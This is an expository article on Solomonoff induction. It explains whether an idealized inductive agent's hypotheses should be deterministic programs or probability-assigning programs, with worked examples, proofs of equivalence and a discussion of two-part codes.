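# Deterministic and stochastic hypotheses in idealized inductive agents

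## Predicting a sequence by weighing programs

An idealized inductive agent is a mathematical model of a learner with unlimited computing power. It predicts its next observation by considering every explanation that a computer program could express. Simpler explanations start with more weight, and the weights change as data come in. The best-known model of this kind is Solomonoff induction. Nobody can run it, but researchers in machine learning, the philosophy of induction and AI safety use it to describe what ideal learning from data would look like.

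The designer of such an agent must choose its hypothesis class, the set of explanations to which the agent gives prior weight. An explanation could be a deterministic program that prints one exact sequence of observations, or a program that gives probabilities for what comes next. Researchers disagree about whether this choice matters. Nearly all the vocabulary needed to follow the disagreement comes from one simple prediction task.

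### The task, with three hypotheses

An agent sees bits one at a time, and before each bit it states probabilities for 0 and 1. In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) takes this as the basic problem of inductive learning because so many other problems translate into it. For example, weather records and lists of raven colours can both be written as strings of bits.

Suppose the agent has only three hypotheses: the bits are all zeros, they alternate as 010101…, or they come from a fair coin. Before seeing any data, it gives them prior weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. To predict the next bit, it averages the hypotheses' predictions by weight, and this average is called the Bayesian mixture. For the first bit, the mixture gives 0 a probability of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 7/8. If the first bit is 0, the agent multiplies each weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to 0, then rescales the weights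 to add up to one, which gives the posterior.

| Data so far | Weight of "all zeros" | Weight of "alternating" | Weight of "fair coin" | Mixture's probability that the next bit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 7/8 |
| 0 | 4/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 | 9/14 |
| 01 | 0 | 4/5 | 1/5 | 9/10 |
| 0101 | 0 | 16/17 | 1/17 | 33/34 |

The agent never picks a winner. After 0101 the fair coin still has some weight, and it would recover quickly if the pattern broke.

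The mixture gives the whole string 0101 a probability of 17/64, of which "alternating" contributes 16/64 and the coin 1/64. Because no hypothesis can contribute a negative amount, the mixture always gives a string at least a quarter of the probability that "alternating" gives it. This property is called dominance, and one prior dominates another if it gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it.

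Regret measures the same thing in bits. A predictor's score on each bit is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to that bit, and its total score is the length of the string under an ideal code based on the predictor. The mixture's regret against a hypothesis is its total score minus the hypothesis's. On 0101 the mixture scores about 1.91 bits and "alternating" scores 0, so the regret is 1.91 bits. Because of dominance, this regret can never exceed 2 bits (the logarithm of 4), however long the string gets. Sterkenburg proves in one line that the mixture's regret against a hypothesis of prior weight $w$ is at most $-\log_2 w$ on every sequence, however the sequence was generated.

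Now let the data be 0110. The data contradict both "all zeros" and "alternating", leaving only the coin. The mixture needs 6 bits to encode the data and the coin needs 4, so the regret is exactly 2 bits. If the coin were not in the class, every hypothesis would have weight zero and the agent could not make a prediction. Results about what a Bayesian agent eventually learns therefore usually rest on realizability, the assumption that the true process is in the hypothesis class with positive prior weight.

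### From three hypotheses to all programs

Solomonoff proposed putting every computable hypothesis into the mixture. A hypothesis is computable if a Turing machine, an idealized computer with an unlimited memory tape, can compute it. A universal Turing machine can simulate all the others. It reads a description of some machine, then an input for that machine, and prints what the machine would have printed, much as a programming language's interpreter does. For example, suppose the bits 110 describe a machine that copies its input. Given 1100101, the universal machine prints 0101. The program is the whole string 1100101, so the program length is 7 bits.

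The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of a string $x$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ and halts. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) compares a thousand 9s in a row with a random thousand-digit number. A short loop prints the 9s, while a program for the random number must contain nearly all of its digits. The definition extends to processes. $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest description of a program for the probabilities of a process $\mu$.

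Short programs should get more weight, and the natural choice is to give a program of length $\ell$ the weight $2^{-\ell}$. If every binary string counted as a program, the $2^\ell$ strings of each length would have a total weight of one, and the sum over all lengths would be infinite. We can avoid this by requiring the programs to form a prefix-free code, a set of strings in which none is the beginning of another. The set 0, 10, 110, 111 is prefix-free, and its weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 add up to one. The set 0, 01 is not prefix-free, because 0 is the beginning of 01. By Kraft's inequality, the weights in any prefix-free code add up to at most one. The weight $2^{-\ell}$ is also the probability that $\ell$ flips of a fair coin spell out a given program of length $\ell$.

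Sequence prediction needs a machine that prints its output as it runs. A monotone machine reads its input from left to right, writes its output from left to right, and never erases. For example, a monotone machine might print every input bit twice. After reading 01, it has printed 0011, and further input can only extend the output. Some monotone machines print forever after reading a few bits.

Some programs eventually stop printing. For example, suppose a machine reads one coin flip, then prints zeros forever if it reads a 0, or a single 1 and nothing more if it reads a 1. Its output begins with 1 half the time but never begins with 10 or 11, so half of the probability is lost. A semimeasure is an assignment of probabilities to strings that allows such losses. Formally, $\nu$ is a semimeasure if the empty string gets at most 1 and $\nu(x) \ge \nu(x0) + \nu(x1)$ for every string $x$. Because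 of the halting problem, no algorithm can find all the programs that stop printing and exclude them. Hutter (2011), in *Universal Learning Theory*, explains that Leonid Levin's solution was to enlarge the class of hypotheses slightly to include semimeasures.

With these pieces one can write down the Solomonoff prior:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The sum includes the programs $p$ that make a universal monotone machine print output beginning with $x$, except those with unneeded bits at the end. If the weights are read as coin-flip probabilities, $M(x)$ is the probability that the machine prints output beginning with $x$ when its input bits are chosen by coin flips. The predicted probability of a 0 after $x$ is $M(x0)/M(x)$.

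A different construction starts from probabilities. A semimeasure is lower semicomputable if a program can compute estimates that approach its values from below, though there may be no way to compute how close the estimates are. A universal mixture is a weighted sum of all lower semicomputable semimeasures, each with positive weight, commonly $2^{-K(\nu)}$. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, proved that the two constructions produce the same set of priors, setting aside the value at the empty string.

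Such a prior dominates every computable way of predicting. Arbital's introductory page *Solomonoff induction* illustrates this by comparing the mixture with the reader. If a program could simulate the reader guessing the bits, the mixture includes that program with a tiny weight. The mixture's regret against the reader is then at most the number of bits needed to describe the reader, which is enormous but doesn't grow with the data.

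### Three things called a "hypothesis"

Writers on this subject use "hypothesis" for three kinds of object, which are easy to confuse. The string 0101 shows the differences.

A single-sequence program, the strict form of a deterministic hypothesis, takes no further input and prints one fixed sequence. "Print 01 forever" and "Print 0101, then ones forever" both give the string 0101 probability one, but the first predicts with certainty that a 0 comes next, and the second predicts a 1. A program whose output starts any other way gives 0101 probability zero, so observing that string rules it out.

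A random-input program is also deterministic, but it keeps reading bits from a tape filled by fair coin flips, so its output varies with the flips. The copying machine prints 0101 when the first four flips are 0101, which has probability 1/16. Another program reads two flips for each bit it prints, and prints 1 if both flips are 1 and 0 otherwise. It behaves like a biased coin that lands on 1 a quarter of the time, so it prints 0101 with probability 3/4 × 1/4 × 3/4 × 1/4 = 9/256, or about 3.5%.

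A stochastic hypothesis is a program that assigns a probability to each possible continuation of the data. The program itself uses no randomness and does not generate samples of the data. Given 0101, the program for the lopsided coin returns the sequence's probability, 9/256. For the next bit, it returns 1/4 for a 1 and 3/4 for a 0.

A single sequence is a special case of a stochastic hypothesis, one that gives probability one to every beginning of that sequence and zero to all other strings. Random-input programs also correspond to stochastic hypotheses. Wood and colleagues state the lemma that, apart from a detail about the empty string, the lower semicomputable semimeasures are exactly the output probabilities of monotone machines that read coin flips. Single-sequence programs seem much less expressive, because no single one can give 0101 a probability strictly between zero and one.

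### Solomonoff's convergence theorem

The main reason to take the Solomonoff prior seriously is a theorem about its errors. Let the data come from a computable process $\mu$, which may be random. At step $t$, compare the probability that $M$ gives to each possible next bit $a$ with the true probability, given the earlier bits $x_{<t}$. Square the differences, average over the sequences that $\mu$ could produce, and add up over all time. Hutter gives the result in this form:

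$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbf{E}\Big[\sum_{a} \big(M(a \mid x_{<t}) - \mu(a \mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big] \le K(\mu)\ln 2 + O(1)$$

The term $O(1)$ is a constant that does not depend on $\mu$. The total expected error over an infinite future is therefore at most a constant times the complexity of the true process, plus this $O(1)$ constant. If it takes 100 bits to describe the process, the total is at most about 69, ignoring the additive constant. The squared error can then exceed 0.01 at no more than about 6,900 steps on average.

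The proof is short once dominance is in place:

1. Since $\mu$ is one of the hypotheses, $M(x) \ge c \cdot 2^{-K(\mu)}\mu(x)$ for every string $x$, with a fixed constant $c$.
2. Taking logarithms, $\ln\big(\mu(x)/M(x)\big) \le K(\mu)\ln 2 + \ln(1/c)$. The left side is the regret of $M$ against the true process, in natural units.
3. Average the left side over the strings of length $n$ that $\mu$ produces. The result is the relative entropy between $\mu$ and $M$, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are.
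4. The probability of a string is a product of one-step probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum. The relative entropy therefore splits into one expected term for each bit.
5. Each of these terms is at least as large as the squared difference in the theorem. The squared differences up to step $n$ thus add up to no more than the bound in step 2, and since $n$ does not appear in that bound, it covers the infinite sum as well.

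The argument uses little besides dominance. It is even simpler when the source is a single computable sequence, because there is nothing to average over. In that case, one minus the probability that $M$ assigns to the correct next bit, summed over all steps, is at most $\ln 2$ times the length of the shortest program for the sequence.

The theorem guarantees good prediction, which is weaker than finding the true hypothesis. Hutter points out that the posterior may never settle on the true hypothesis if a rival's predictions become indistinguishable from its own. The theorem also bounds only the total error, not when errors occur. In *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, Hutter (2007) notes that such bounds give no guarantee about the next observation after a given number of observations.

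The theorem assumes that the source is computable. This is enough for realizability, because the class contains every computable process. Rathmanner and Hutter consider the assumption very weak, arguing that every physical system known to science is computable. They acknowledge that quantum mechanics implies truly random events, but reply that a Turing machine with access to a random source can capture those too. Sterkenburg, however, holds that computability is still an inductive assumption, and that it amounts to a claim about nature that is hard to evaluate.

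The other requirement is unlimited computation, which is unavoidable by an argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Given any computable predictor, one can construct a sequence by running the predictor at each step and choosing a next bit to which it gave a probability of at most 1/2. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, yet the predictor never learns it. A predictor that learns every computable sequence must therefore be uncomputable. $M$ is lower semicomputable, as *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) records. Its predictions are harder to approximate because each is a ratio of two values of $M$. Sterkenburg notes that one can approximate them in the limit but cannot be sure that the latest estimate improves on the one before.

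### The choice of universal machine

All of these definitions depend on the choice of universal machine, and there are infinitely many. A translator, which is a fixed piece of code, can make one machine behave like another. If the translator takes 10 bits, switching machines raises a string's complexity by at most 10 bits and lowers its prior probability by at most a factor of 1,024. This result, called the invariance theorem, is why authors often speak of "the" Solomonoff prior.

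But translators can be arbitrarily long. Rathmanner and Hutter concede that for any string, however complex, some universal machine gives it a complexity of 1. An agent built on that machine would be absurdly biased towards the string from the outset. They propose allowing only "natural" machines, meaning roughly those with a short interpreter on a reference machine that everyone accepts. They admit that no reference machine has been universally accepted so far, and that choosing the most natural machine as the reference would be circular.

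According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the universal machine is the only parameter in the definition of $M$, and prediction succeeds in the long run even for terrible choices of it. Sterkenburg stresses that two choices of machine can disagree about the probability of a given string by any ratio, and that for any two such priors there are sequences on which their predictions never converge. These statements are compatible because the theorem behind the first covers data from computable processes only with probability one, which leaves out some exceptional sequences. The theorem also sets no limit on how long accurate prediction may take. The choice of machine therefore doesn't affect whether predictions eventually become accurate on computable sources, but it can determine which hypotheses have the most weight after any particular amount of data.

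Researchers also dispute how much simplicity contributes to the predictor's success. Sterkenburg argues that universal dominance makes the predictor reliable and that it is unclear what Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, adds. Wood and colleagues likewise observe that the convergence proof needs only dominance, so any positive weights would do, though the constant in the bound would change. Hutter replies in part that, up to an additive constant, no other prior that a short program can compute gives better bounds than $2^{-K}$, but "short" again depends on the choice of machine. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) accepts this dependence and treats the machine as the learner's "information vantage point". It proves that the learner's regret against any rival predictor, meaning how much better the rival does, is bounded by the information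 the rival already shared with the data.

### Where the ideas came from, and AIXI

In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964), Solomonoff proposed several models of induction. In one, a sequence's prior probability depends on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine produce it. He cautioned in the abstract that the paper contains few rigorous results. Alexander Zvonkin and Leonid Levin supplied the framework of semimeasures in 1970, and Solomonoff published the convergence theorem in 1978.

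AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, extends the predictor to an agent that acts. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as weighting computable environments by Solomonoff's prior and maximizing its expected total reward across them. AIXI's hypotheses are programs for environments that respond to its actions, so anyone defining an AIXI-like agent must also choose between deterministic and stochastic programs.

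## The view that the choice makes no difference

Solomonoff's 1964 paper contained both kinds of hypothesis. Machine Learning Subwiki's *Variants of Solomonoff induction*, a table of published definitions, lists his equation 7 as deterministic, because it sums over the programs of a universal machine, and his equation 13, a weighted sum over computable probability distributions, as stochastic. Later authors have mostly treated the two as interchangeable. For example, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), a paper on AI safety, says in a footnote that definitions of Solomonoff induction "all share the key properties".

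The case for this view relies on programs that take random input. The view looks wrong at first because a program that outputs a single sequence can't give heads a probability of one half.

### The same predictions from a tape of coin flips

A deterministic machine can reproduce the predictions of the earlier agent, whose three hypotheses were "all zeros", "alternating" and "fair coin", with prior weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. If the machine's tape starts with 0, it prints zeros forever. If the tape starts with 10, it prints 010101… forever. If the tape starts with 11, it copies the rest of the tape to its output.

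If the tape is filled with fair coin flips, the output begins with 0101 when the tape starts with 10, which has probability 1/4, or with 110101, which has probability 1/64. The total is 17/64, the same probability that the Bayesian mixture gave to 0101. For 01010 the total is 1/4 + 1/128 = 33/128. Dividing this by 17/64 gives a probability of 33/34 that a 0 comes next, which is also the mixture's prediction. The first flips select each hypothesis with its prior probability, and the later flips supply any randomness that hypothesis needs.

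The fair coin works the same way on a universal machine. Suppose its code is 1001. In the stochastic version, 1001 is a program that returns the probability $2^{-n}$ for any string of $n$ bits. In the deterministic version, 1001 means "print whatever follows".

| Data | Stochastic: prior weight × probability | Deterministic: program that prints the data | Weight of that program |
|---|---|---|---|
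| 0 | 1/16 × 1/2 = 1/32 | 10010 | 1/32 |
| 00 | 1/16 × 1/4 = 1/64 | 100100 | 1/64 |
| 000 | 1/16 × 1/8 = 1/128 | 1001000 | 1/128 |

The rule about prefix-free codes only has to hold among programs that count towards the same string, so these programs don't break it even though 10010 is the beginning of 100100. The strings 00 and 000 aren't mutually exclusive, because any sequence that begins with 000 also begins with 00. The weight of 100100 is the sum of the weights of 1001000 and 1001001, so the machine divides its probability between the two continuations without adding any. Only the codes that select a hypothesis, such as 1001, must be prefix-free with respect to each other, so that the machine can tell where each code ends.

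Updating is equivalent in the two versions, though it looks different. The stochastic agent keeps one fair-coin hypothesis and, before rescaling, halves its weight after every flip. The deterministic agent starts with all the tapes that begin with 1001, and each new flip rules out half of the remaining tapes. At every stage, the total probability of the remaining tapes equals the weight of the fair-coin hypothesis.

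Other probabilities need a more complex interpreter. To simulate a coin that lands on 1 a third of the time, the machine can treat its tape as a binary fraction between 0 and 1, printing 0 if the fraction is below 2/3 and 1 if it is above. If the tape starts with 0, the fraction is at most 1/2, so the machine can print 0 at once. If it starts with 11, the fraction is at least 3/4, so the machine can print 1. If it starts with 10, the machine has to read more of the tape. It therefore prints 0 with probability 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 2/3, which matches the coin. For the second bit, the machine divides each of the two intervals in the same proportions and continues reading.

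### The proof of exact equivalence

Wood and colleagues turned this correspondence into a theorem about all universal machines. In their definition, a universal machine $U$ first reads a code word $I(i)$, which selects the $i$-th monotone machine $T_i$, and then runs $T_i$ on the remaining input $p$. Every program that produces output therefore has the form $I(i)p$. Because the code words are prefix-free, there is only one way to split it. The program's length is $\ell(I(i)) + \ell(p)$, so its weight is a product of two factors, and the sum that defines the Solomonoff prior can be regrouped by machine:

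$$M(x) = \sum_i \sum_{p} 2^{-\ell(I(i))-\ell(p)} = \sum_i 2^{-\ell(I(i))}\,\lambda_i(x)$$

The inner sum covers the inputs $p$ that make $T_i$ print output beginning with $x$, again counting only inputs with no unneeded bits at the end. Its value $\lambda_i(x)$ is the probability that the output of $T_i$ begins with $x$ when its input bits are coin flips.

The right-hand side is a universal mixture. Its weights $2^{-\ell(I(i))}$ are positive and, by Kraft's inequality, sum to at most one. Its components are the output probabilities of all monotone machines, which by the earlier lemma are all the lower semicomputable semimeasures.

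The argument depends heavily on the lemma. The method of binary fractions proves it for probabilities that a program can compute, but a program can only approximate a lower semicomputable semimeasure from below, so the boundaries can't be fixed in advance. Levin outlined a way around this, and *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability* (Sterkenburg, 2015) gives a version in full. The machine keeps a growing list of which inputs lead to which outputs. Whenever the latest estimate for a string exceeds the probability of the inputs already assigned to that string, the machine adds unused inputs to make up the difference, taking them from those assigned to the string without its last bit. Estimates from below can only rise, so the machine never has to withdraw an input. A monotone machine couldn't do so, because it can't erase what it has printed.

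The converse construction turns a universal mixture into a machine. Suppose the mixture gives a weight of 3/8 to the output probabilities of some machine $T$. Since 3/8 = 1/4 + 1/8, one can give $T$ two code words, one of two bits and one of three, and coin flips then produce one of them with probability 3/8. Any weight that a program can approximate from below is a sum of such powers of two, though the sum may be infinite. If the weights add up to at most one, the Kraft–Chaitin theorem guarantees a prefix-free set of code words with the required lengths. The new machine reads a code word, selects the corresponding $T$, and runs it on the rest of the tape, so its output probabilities are those of the mixture.

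Sterkenburg found a gap in this half of the proof. The new machine must be universal, so it must be able to run every monotone machine. But different machines can have the same output probabilities, so a list that covers every semimeasure might leave some machines out. Putting any universal machine $V$ on the list closes the gap. Its output probabilities are already in the mixture, so some machine on the list has the same ones, and $V$ can replace that machine without changing any probability. The new machine can then run $V$ and, through $V$, every other monotone machine.

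Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, extended the result to an agent that is unsure which universal machine to use, so it puts weight on every universal machine and averages their Solomonoff priors. Young proved that this average is itself the Solomonoff prior of some universal machine, so the uncertainty doesn't lead to any new priors. Young also showed that a machine can count as universal even if it prints something on inputs that don't start with a code word, which Wood and colleagues had ruled out.

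### What exactness adds

An older result, which goes back to Zvonkin and Levin, shows that the two constructions agree up to a constant factor. For a Solomonoff prior $M$ and a universal mixture $\xi$, there are constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ such that $M(x) \le c_1\xi(x)$ and $\xi(x) \le c_2 M(x)$ for every string $x$. The two can still disagree about the next bit. If two priors never differ by more than a factor of two and give the same probability to the data so far, one could still give the next bit a 50% chance of being 0 while the other gives it 75%. But their total scores on any sequence can never differ by more than one bit, so such disagreements give neither prior much advantage.

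Wood and colleagues proved a stronger theorem. For every agent that uses random-input programs, there is an agent with stochastic hypotheses that gives exactly the same probability to every nonempty string, and vice versa. The two agents therefore make identical predictions at every step on any data, computable or not.

This theorem is about the two classes of priors and does not specify which members match. If a designer builds $M$ from a universal machine and separately builds a mixture with weights $2^{-K(\nu)}$ from the same machine, the two priors are guaranteed to agree only up to a constant factor. The mixture that matches $M$ exactly has weights set by the lengths of the machine's code words.

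Rathmanner and Hutter find the agreement between the constructions surprising because they start from opposite principles. The mixture favours simple hypotheses by design. The sum over programs can start from indifference, giving equal weight to every program of some very large length $\ell$. A program of $k$ bits can be padded to that length in $2^{\ell-k}$ ways, so its padded versions have a total weight of $2^{-k}$. Short programs therefore still get more weight, which Rathmanner and Hutter regard as a justification of Occam's razor.

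Sterkenburg weakens this argument by showing that the fair coin isn't essential. Filling the tape with a coin that lands on 1 nine times out of ten gives the same class of priors. So does any computable random source that gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability, though with a restriction on which code words the machine may use. With the biased coin, two programs of the same length can have very different weights, so it's hard to see the prior as expressing either indifference or a preference for short programs.

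He also shows that the weights in a universal mixture can be rewritten without changing the prior. For example, suppose one component is an equal blend of "alternating" and "fair coin" and has a weight of 1/8. Moving this weight to the two ingredients, 1/16 each, changes none of the predictions. The class of lower semicomputable semimeasures contains a vast number of such blends, so a predictor doesn't determine how much weight each stochastic hypothesis has. This ambiguity doesn't affect predictions, and it supports the view that the form of the hypotheses is a matter of description. But anyone reasoning about the weight of a particular explanation has to specify how the mixture is written.

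### Averages of deterministic environments

Hutter explains the equivalence more intuitively by noting that the stochastic hypotheses lie in the convex hull of the deterministic ones. The convex hull of a set is everything one can form by taking weighted averages of its members. For example, the convex hull of 1 and 2 is the interval from 1 to 2. Rathmanner and Hutter illustrate the idea with two doors, one hiding a cat and the other a dog. Each arrangement fixes which animal is behind which door, but someone who gives 60% probability to one arrangement and 40% to the other has a probabilistic prediction about what is behind the first door. Rathmanner and Hutter conclude that "every stochastic environment is equivalent to some mixture of deterministic environments".

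For a fixed number of coin flips, this is easy to check. Averaging 00, 01, 10 and 11 with a weight of 1/4 each gives exactly the fair coin's distribution over two flips. Ten flips require 1,024 equally weighted strings. But an endless series of flips has uncountably many possible outcomes, each with probability zero, so no list of separately weighted sequences can reproduce its distribution. Nearly all of these outcomes are also sequences that no program can print.

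The remark is still correct if a "deterministic environment" means a machine together with the full contents of its endless tape. The coin flips then provide the average over uncountably many environments. The formula for $M$ makes this easy to miss because it is a sum over finite programs. The program 1001000 prints 000 and then waits for more input, so it makes no prediction about the fourth bit. The prediction comes from the two longer programs that continue it. The sum for $M(0000)$ includes programs that weren't in the sum for $M(000)$, whereas a mixture of single-sequence programs starts with all its hypotheses and only removes those that fail.

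### Single-sequence programs without the tape

Suppose a designer omits the random tape and allows only single-sequence programs. Each program $p$ has weight $2^{-\ell(p)}$, and $D(x)$ is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with $x$. An agent that uses $D$ does well on data that some program prints, because its regret against that program is at most the program's length. But it is not equivalent to an agent with stochastic hypotheses when the data are coin flips.

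There are only countably many programs, so they print only countably many sequences. A fair coin matches the first $n$ bits of any given sequence with probability $2^{-n}$, which shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, so it produces that whole sequence with probability zero. A countable sum of zeros is zero, so with probability one the coin produces a sequence that isn't in the hypothesis class, and realizability fails.

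The theory of algorithmic randomness shows how badly single programs do on such data. *Key developments in algorithmic randomness* (2020) explains that a fair coin will, with probability one, produce a Martin-Löf random sequence, meaning one that passes every computable test for patterns in a certain broad class. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) proves that a sequence is Martin-Löf random exactly when there is a constant $c$ such that, for every $n$, its first $n$ bits have complexity at least $n - c$. A program that prints the flips so far and halts is therefore never more than $c$ bits shorter than the flips themselves.

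How much does the agent lose? The fair-coin hypothesis needs $n$ bits to encode $n$ flips, so the agent's regret against it is

$$R_n = -\log_2 D(x_{1:n}) - n = -\log_2\big(2^n D(x_{1:n})\big)$$

where $x_{1:n}$ stands for the first $n$ flips. The regret grows without bound if the ratio $2^n D(x_{1:n})$ shrinks to zero. The following argument shows that it does, with probability one:

1. Choose a small number $\varepsilon$, and set aside a finite list of programs that includes all but $\varepsilon$ of the total weight.
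2. With probability one, the flips eventually differ from the output of every program on the list. From then on, only the remaining programs contribute to the ratio.
3. The average contribution of the remaining programs, taken over all $2^n$ equally likely strings of flips, is at most $\varepsilon$. The factor $2^n$ cancels the probability $2^{-n}$ of each string, which leaves the sum of their weights.
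4. Given the flips so far, the expected value of this contribution after the next flip is never higher than its present value. By an inequality due to the mathematician Jean Ville, the probability that it ever reaches $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ is then at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.
5. With probability at least $1-\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, the ratio thus falls below $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ and stays there, and the regret stays above $\tfrac12\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$.

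For example, if $\varepsilon = 2^{-20}$, the regret eventually stays above 10 bits with probability at least 1,023/1,024. Since $\varepsilon$ can be arbitrarily small, the regret eventually exceeds any given level and stays above it.

The growth is very slow, however. For any string of $n$ flips there is a program that contains a description of $n$, followed by the flips themselves. The description marks where the flips end and takes $K(n)$ bits. The whole program is about $n + K(n) + c$ bits long, where $c$ is a constant for the instructions. So $D(x_{1:n}) \ge 2^{-n-K(n)-c}$, and the regret is at most $K(n) + c$. According to Hutter, $K(n)$ lies between about $\log n$ and $\log n + 2\log\log n$ for most numbers. After a million flips, that is typically between 20 and 29 bits plus the constant, compared with the million bits that the fair coin needs.

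Round numbers can tighten the bound. After 734,561 flips, there are $2^{265{,}439}$ programs that write out a million flips and agree with the data so far. Each contains 265,439 extra bits, which reduces its weight by a factor of $2^{265{,}439}$, so the number of programs cancels the reduction. The regret is therefore at most $K(1{,}000{,}000) + c$, which is a tighter bound because a million is a simpler number than 734,561.

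A lemma of Wood and colleagues leads to a similar bound for data of any kind. They take a program that prints at least $n$ bits and add an instruction to stop after exactly $n$. The instruction lengthens the program by $K(n)$ bits plus a constant. The resulting program needs no further input, so it is a single-sequence program, provided the class includes programs that stop. Summing over all programs that print $x_{1:n}$ gives $D(x_{1:n}) \ge c' \cdot 2^{-K(n)} M(x_{1:n})$ for some positive constant $c'$. Dropping the tape therefore adds at most about $K(n)$ bits of loss over the first $n$ predictions.

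How serious this exception is depends on what one wants from the agent. The loss per flip shrinks to zero, so the agent's average performance on coin flips approaches that of the fair-coin hypothesis. But Solomonoff's theorem gives a fixed limit on the total expected loss over an infinite future, and the agent without a tape has no such limit. Its explanations are also strange, because after a million flips every surviving program reproduces all million of them and none describes a coin. The good predictions come from averaging a huge number of these programs, so the agent has to keep the whole mixture rather than predict with the single best program.

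### Why shared dominance isn't enough

One quick argument for the equivalence is that both constructions dominate every lower semicomputable semimeasure, and any two lower semicomputable semimeasures with that property agree up to a constant factor. Some papers start from dominance alone. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (2026) lets $M$ be any semimeasure that has this property, and *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) calls such a semimeasure "algorithmic probability", the name for the coin-flip construction.

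But dominance doesn't imply that a prior is a Solomonoff prior. Wood and colleagues give a counterexample. They start with any dominant semimeasure, set the probability of each first bit to 1/2, and halve the original probabilities of all longer strings. The result is still dominant, because no string has lost more than half of its probability. But it can't be a universal mixture, because every universal mixture loses some probability before the first bit. Young explains that a universal machine must be able to imitate a machine that never prints anything, and coin flips select that machine with positive probability. A machine that always prints a first bit can't imitate it, and so isn't universal.

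The difference doesn't affect Solomonoff's convergence theorem, and Wood and colleagues leave open whether the extra properties of Solomonoff priors have any benefits. Still, two dominant priors can differ in ways that matter, so shared dominance is a poor reason to expect the same behaviour. Some researchers normalize $M$, rescaling its predictions at each step so that the probabilities of 0 and 1 add up to one. This never lowers the probability of a string, so the normalized version also dominates. Yet *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) cites a proof by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane that the ordinary $M$ can fail to learn a simple pattern that covers only some of the bits, while the normalized version learns all computable patterns of this kind. In one such pattern, every second bit repeats the one before it, while the other bits follow no computable rule. The result doesn't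 contradict the equivalence theorem, because the normalized version isn't lower semicomputable.

### How large a constant factor can be

Two priors that agree up to a constant factor can still differ enormously. If the translator between their universal machines is 100 bits long, the priors can differ by a factor of up to $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$.

These factors matter less for long-run prediction than their size suggests. A factor of $2^{100}$ in probability is 100 bits of regret, spread over an infinite future. Over a million observations, it averages to a factor of about 1.00007 per observation. Sterkenburg makes a related point about any two fixed universal priors. The $t$-th root of the probability that a prior gives to the first $t$ bits is a kind of average probability per bit, and the values for the two priors converge as $t$ grows.

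The factors matter much more for the relative weight of two explanations after a limited amount of data. Suppose a change of prior multiplies the odds against some hypothesis by $2^{100}$. If this hypothesis gives each observation twice the probability that its rival does, it needs 100 observations to make up the difference, but if the two make the same predictions, no amount of data will be enough. Constant factors therefore matter in disputes over simulation hypotheses, which can agree with ordinary physics about everything the agent has seen.

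Any string has the same probability under an agent with random-input programs as under its matching stochastic mixture, so the factor between them is exactly one. Larger factors come from changing the universal machine or the weights while switching from one kind of hypothesis to the other, not from determinism.

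## The view that hypotheses should carry probabilities

Random-input programs and stochastic hypotheses lead to the same predictions, so the case for probabilities rests mainly on what makes a good explanation. On this view, a good explanation separates the pattern in the data from the noise. Vitányi, in *Meaningful Information*, gives the example of a record of astronomical observations. One part of its description states the laws of gravity, and the other lists the measurement errors. A single-sequence program for the record must contain both, but it need not mark where the laws end and the errors begin.

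### Two-part codes

A two-part code makes the separation explicit. It first states a hypothesis $H$ and then describes the data $D$ with the help of $H$, so its total length is

$$L(H) + L(D \mid H)$$

If $H$ is stochastic, the second part takes $-\log_2 P(D \mid H)$ bits, where $P(D \mid H)$ is the probability of the data under $H$. The rule is to choose the hypothesis with the shortest total length.

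Suppose a 1,000-bit string contains 250 ones in no particular order. Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, describe such a string by giving the number of ones and then the string's position in a list of all strings with that many ones. The number of ones takes 10 bits, and the position takes 807. The table compares this description with two others, ignoring the few bits needed for instructions and the length of the string.

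| Hypothesis | Bits for the hypothesis | Bits for the data given the hypothesis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any string of 1,000 bits | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Any such string with 250 ones | 10 | 807 | 817 |
| Exactly this string | 817 | 0 | 817 |

Stating the number of ones takes 10 bits and shortens the encoding of the data by 193 bits. The single-sequence program in the last row has the same total length as the row above, so total length alone isn't enough to choose between them. Defenders of probabilities prefer the 10-bit hypothesis because the other 807 bits only record the order of the ones, which is noise.

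Two schools of statistics use this rule. Chris Wallace and David Boulton introduced minimum message length in 1968, and Jorma Rissanen proposed minimum description length in 1978. Wallace's approach is explicitly Bayesian. A hypothesis with prior probability $w$ takes $-\log_2 w$ bits to state, so when the hypotheses form a simple list, the one with the highest posterior probability gives the shortest message. For the earlier agent with three hypotheses, the string 0101 takes 2 bits under "alternating" and 6 under "fair coin". The rule selects "alternating" and drops the coin, while the Bayesian mixture keeps both and has stronger guarantees against error.

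The rule also limits how precisely a hypothesis should state its numbers. Stating the bias of a coin to the nearest 1/32 takes about 5 bits, and for the data above, this rounding adds at most about one bit to the second part. Stating the bias to the nearest 1/1,024 would take 5 more bits and save at most about one, so the total description would be longer.

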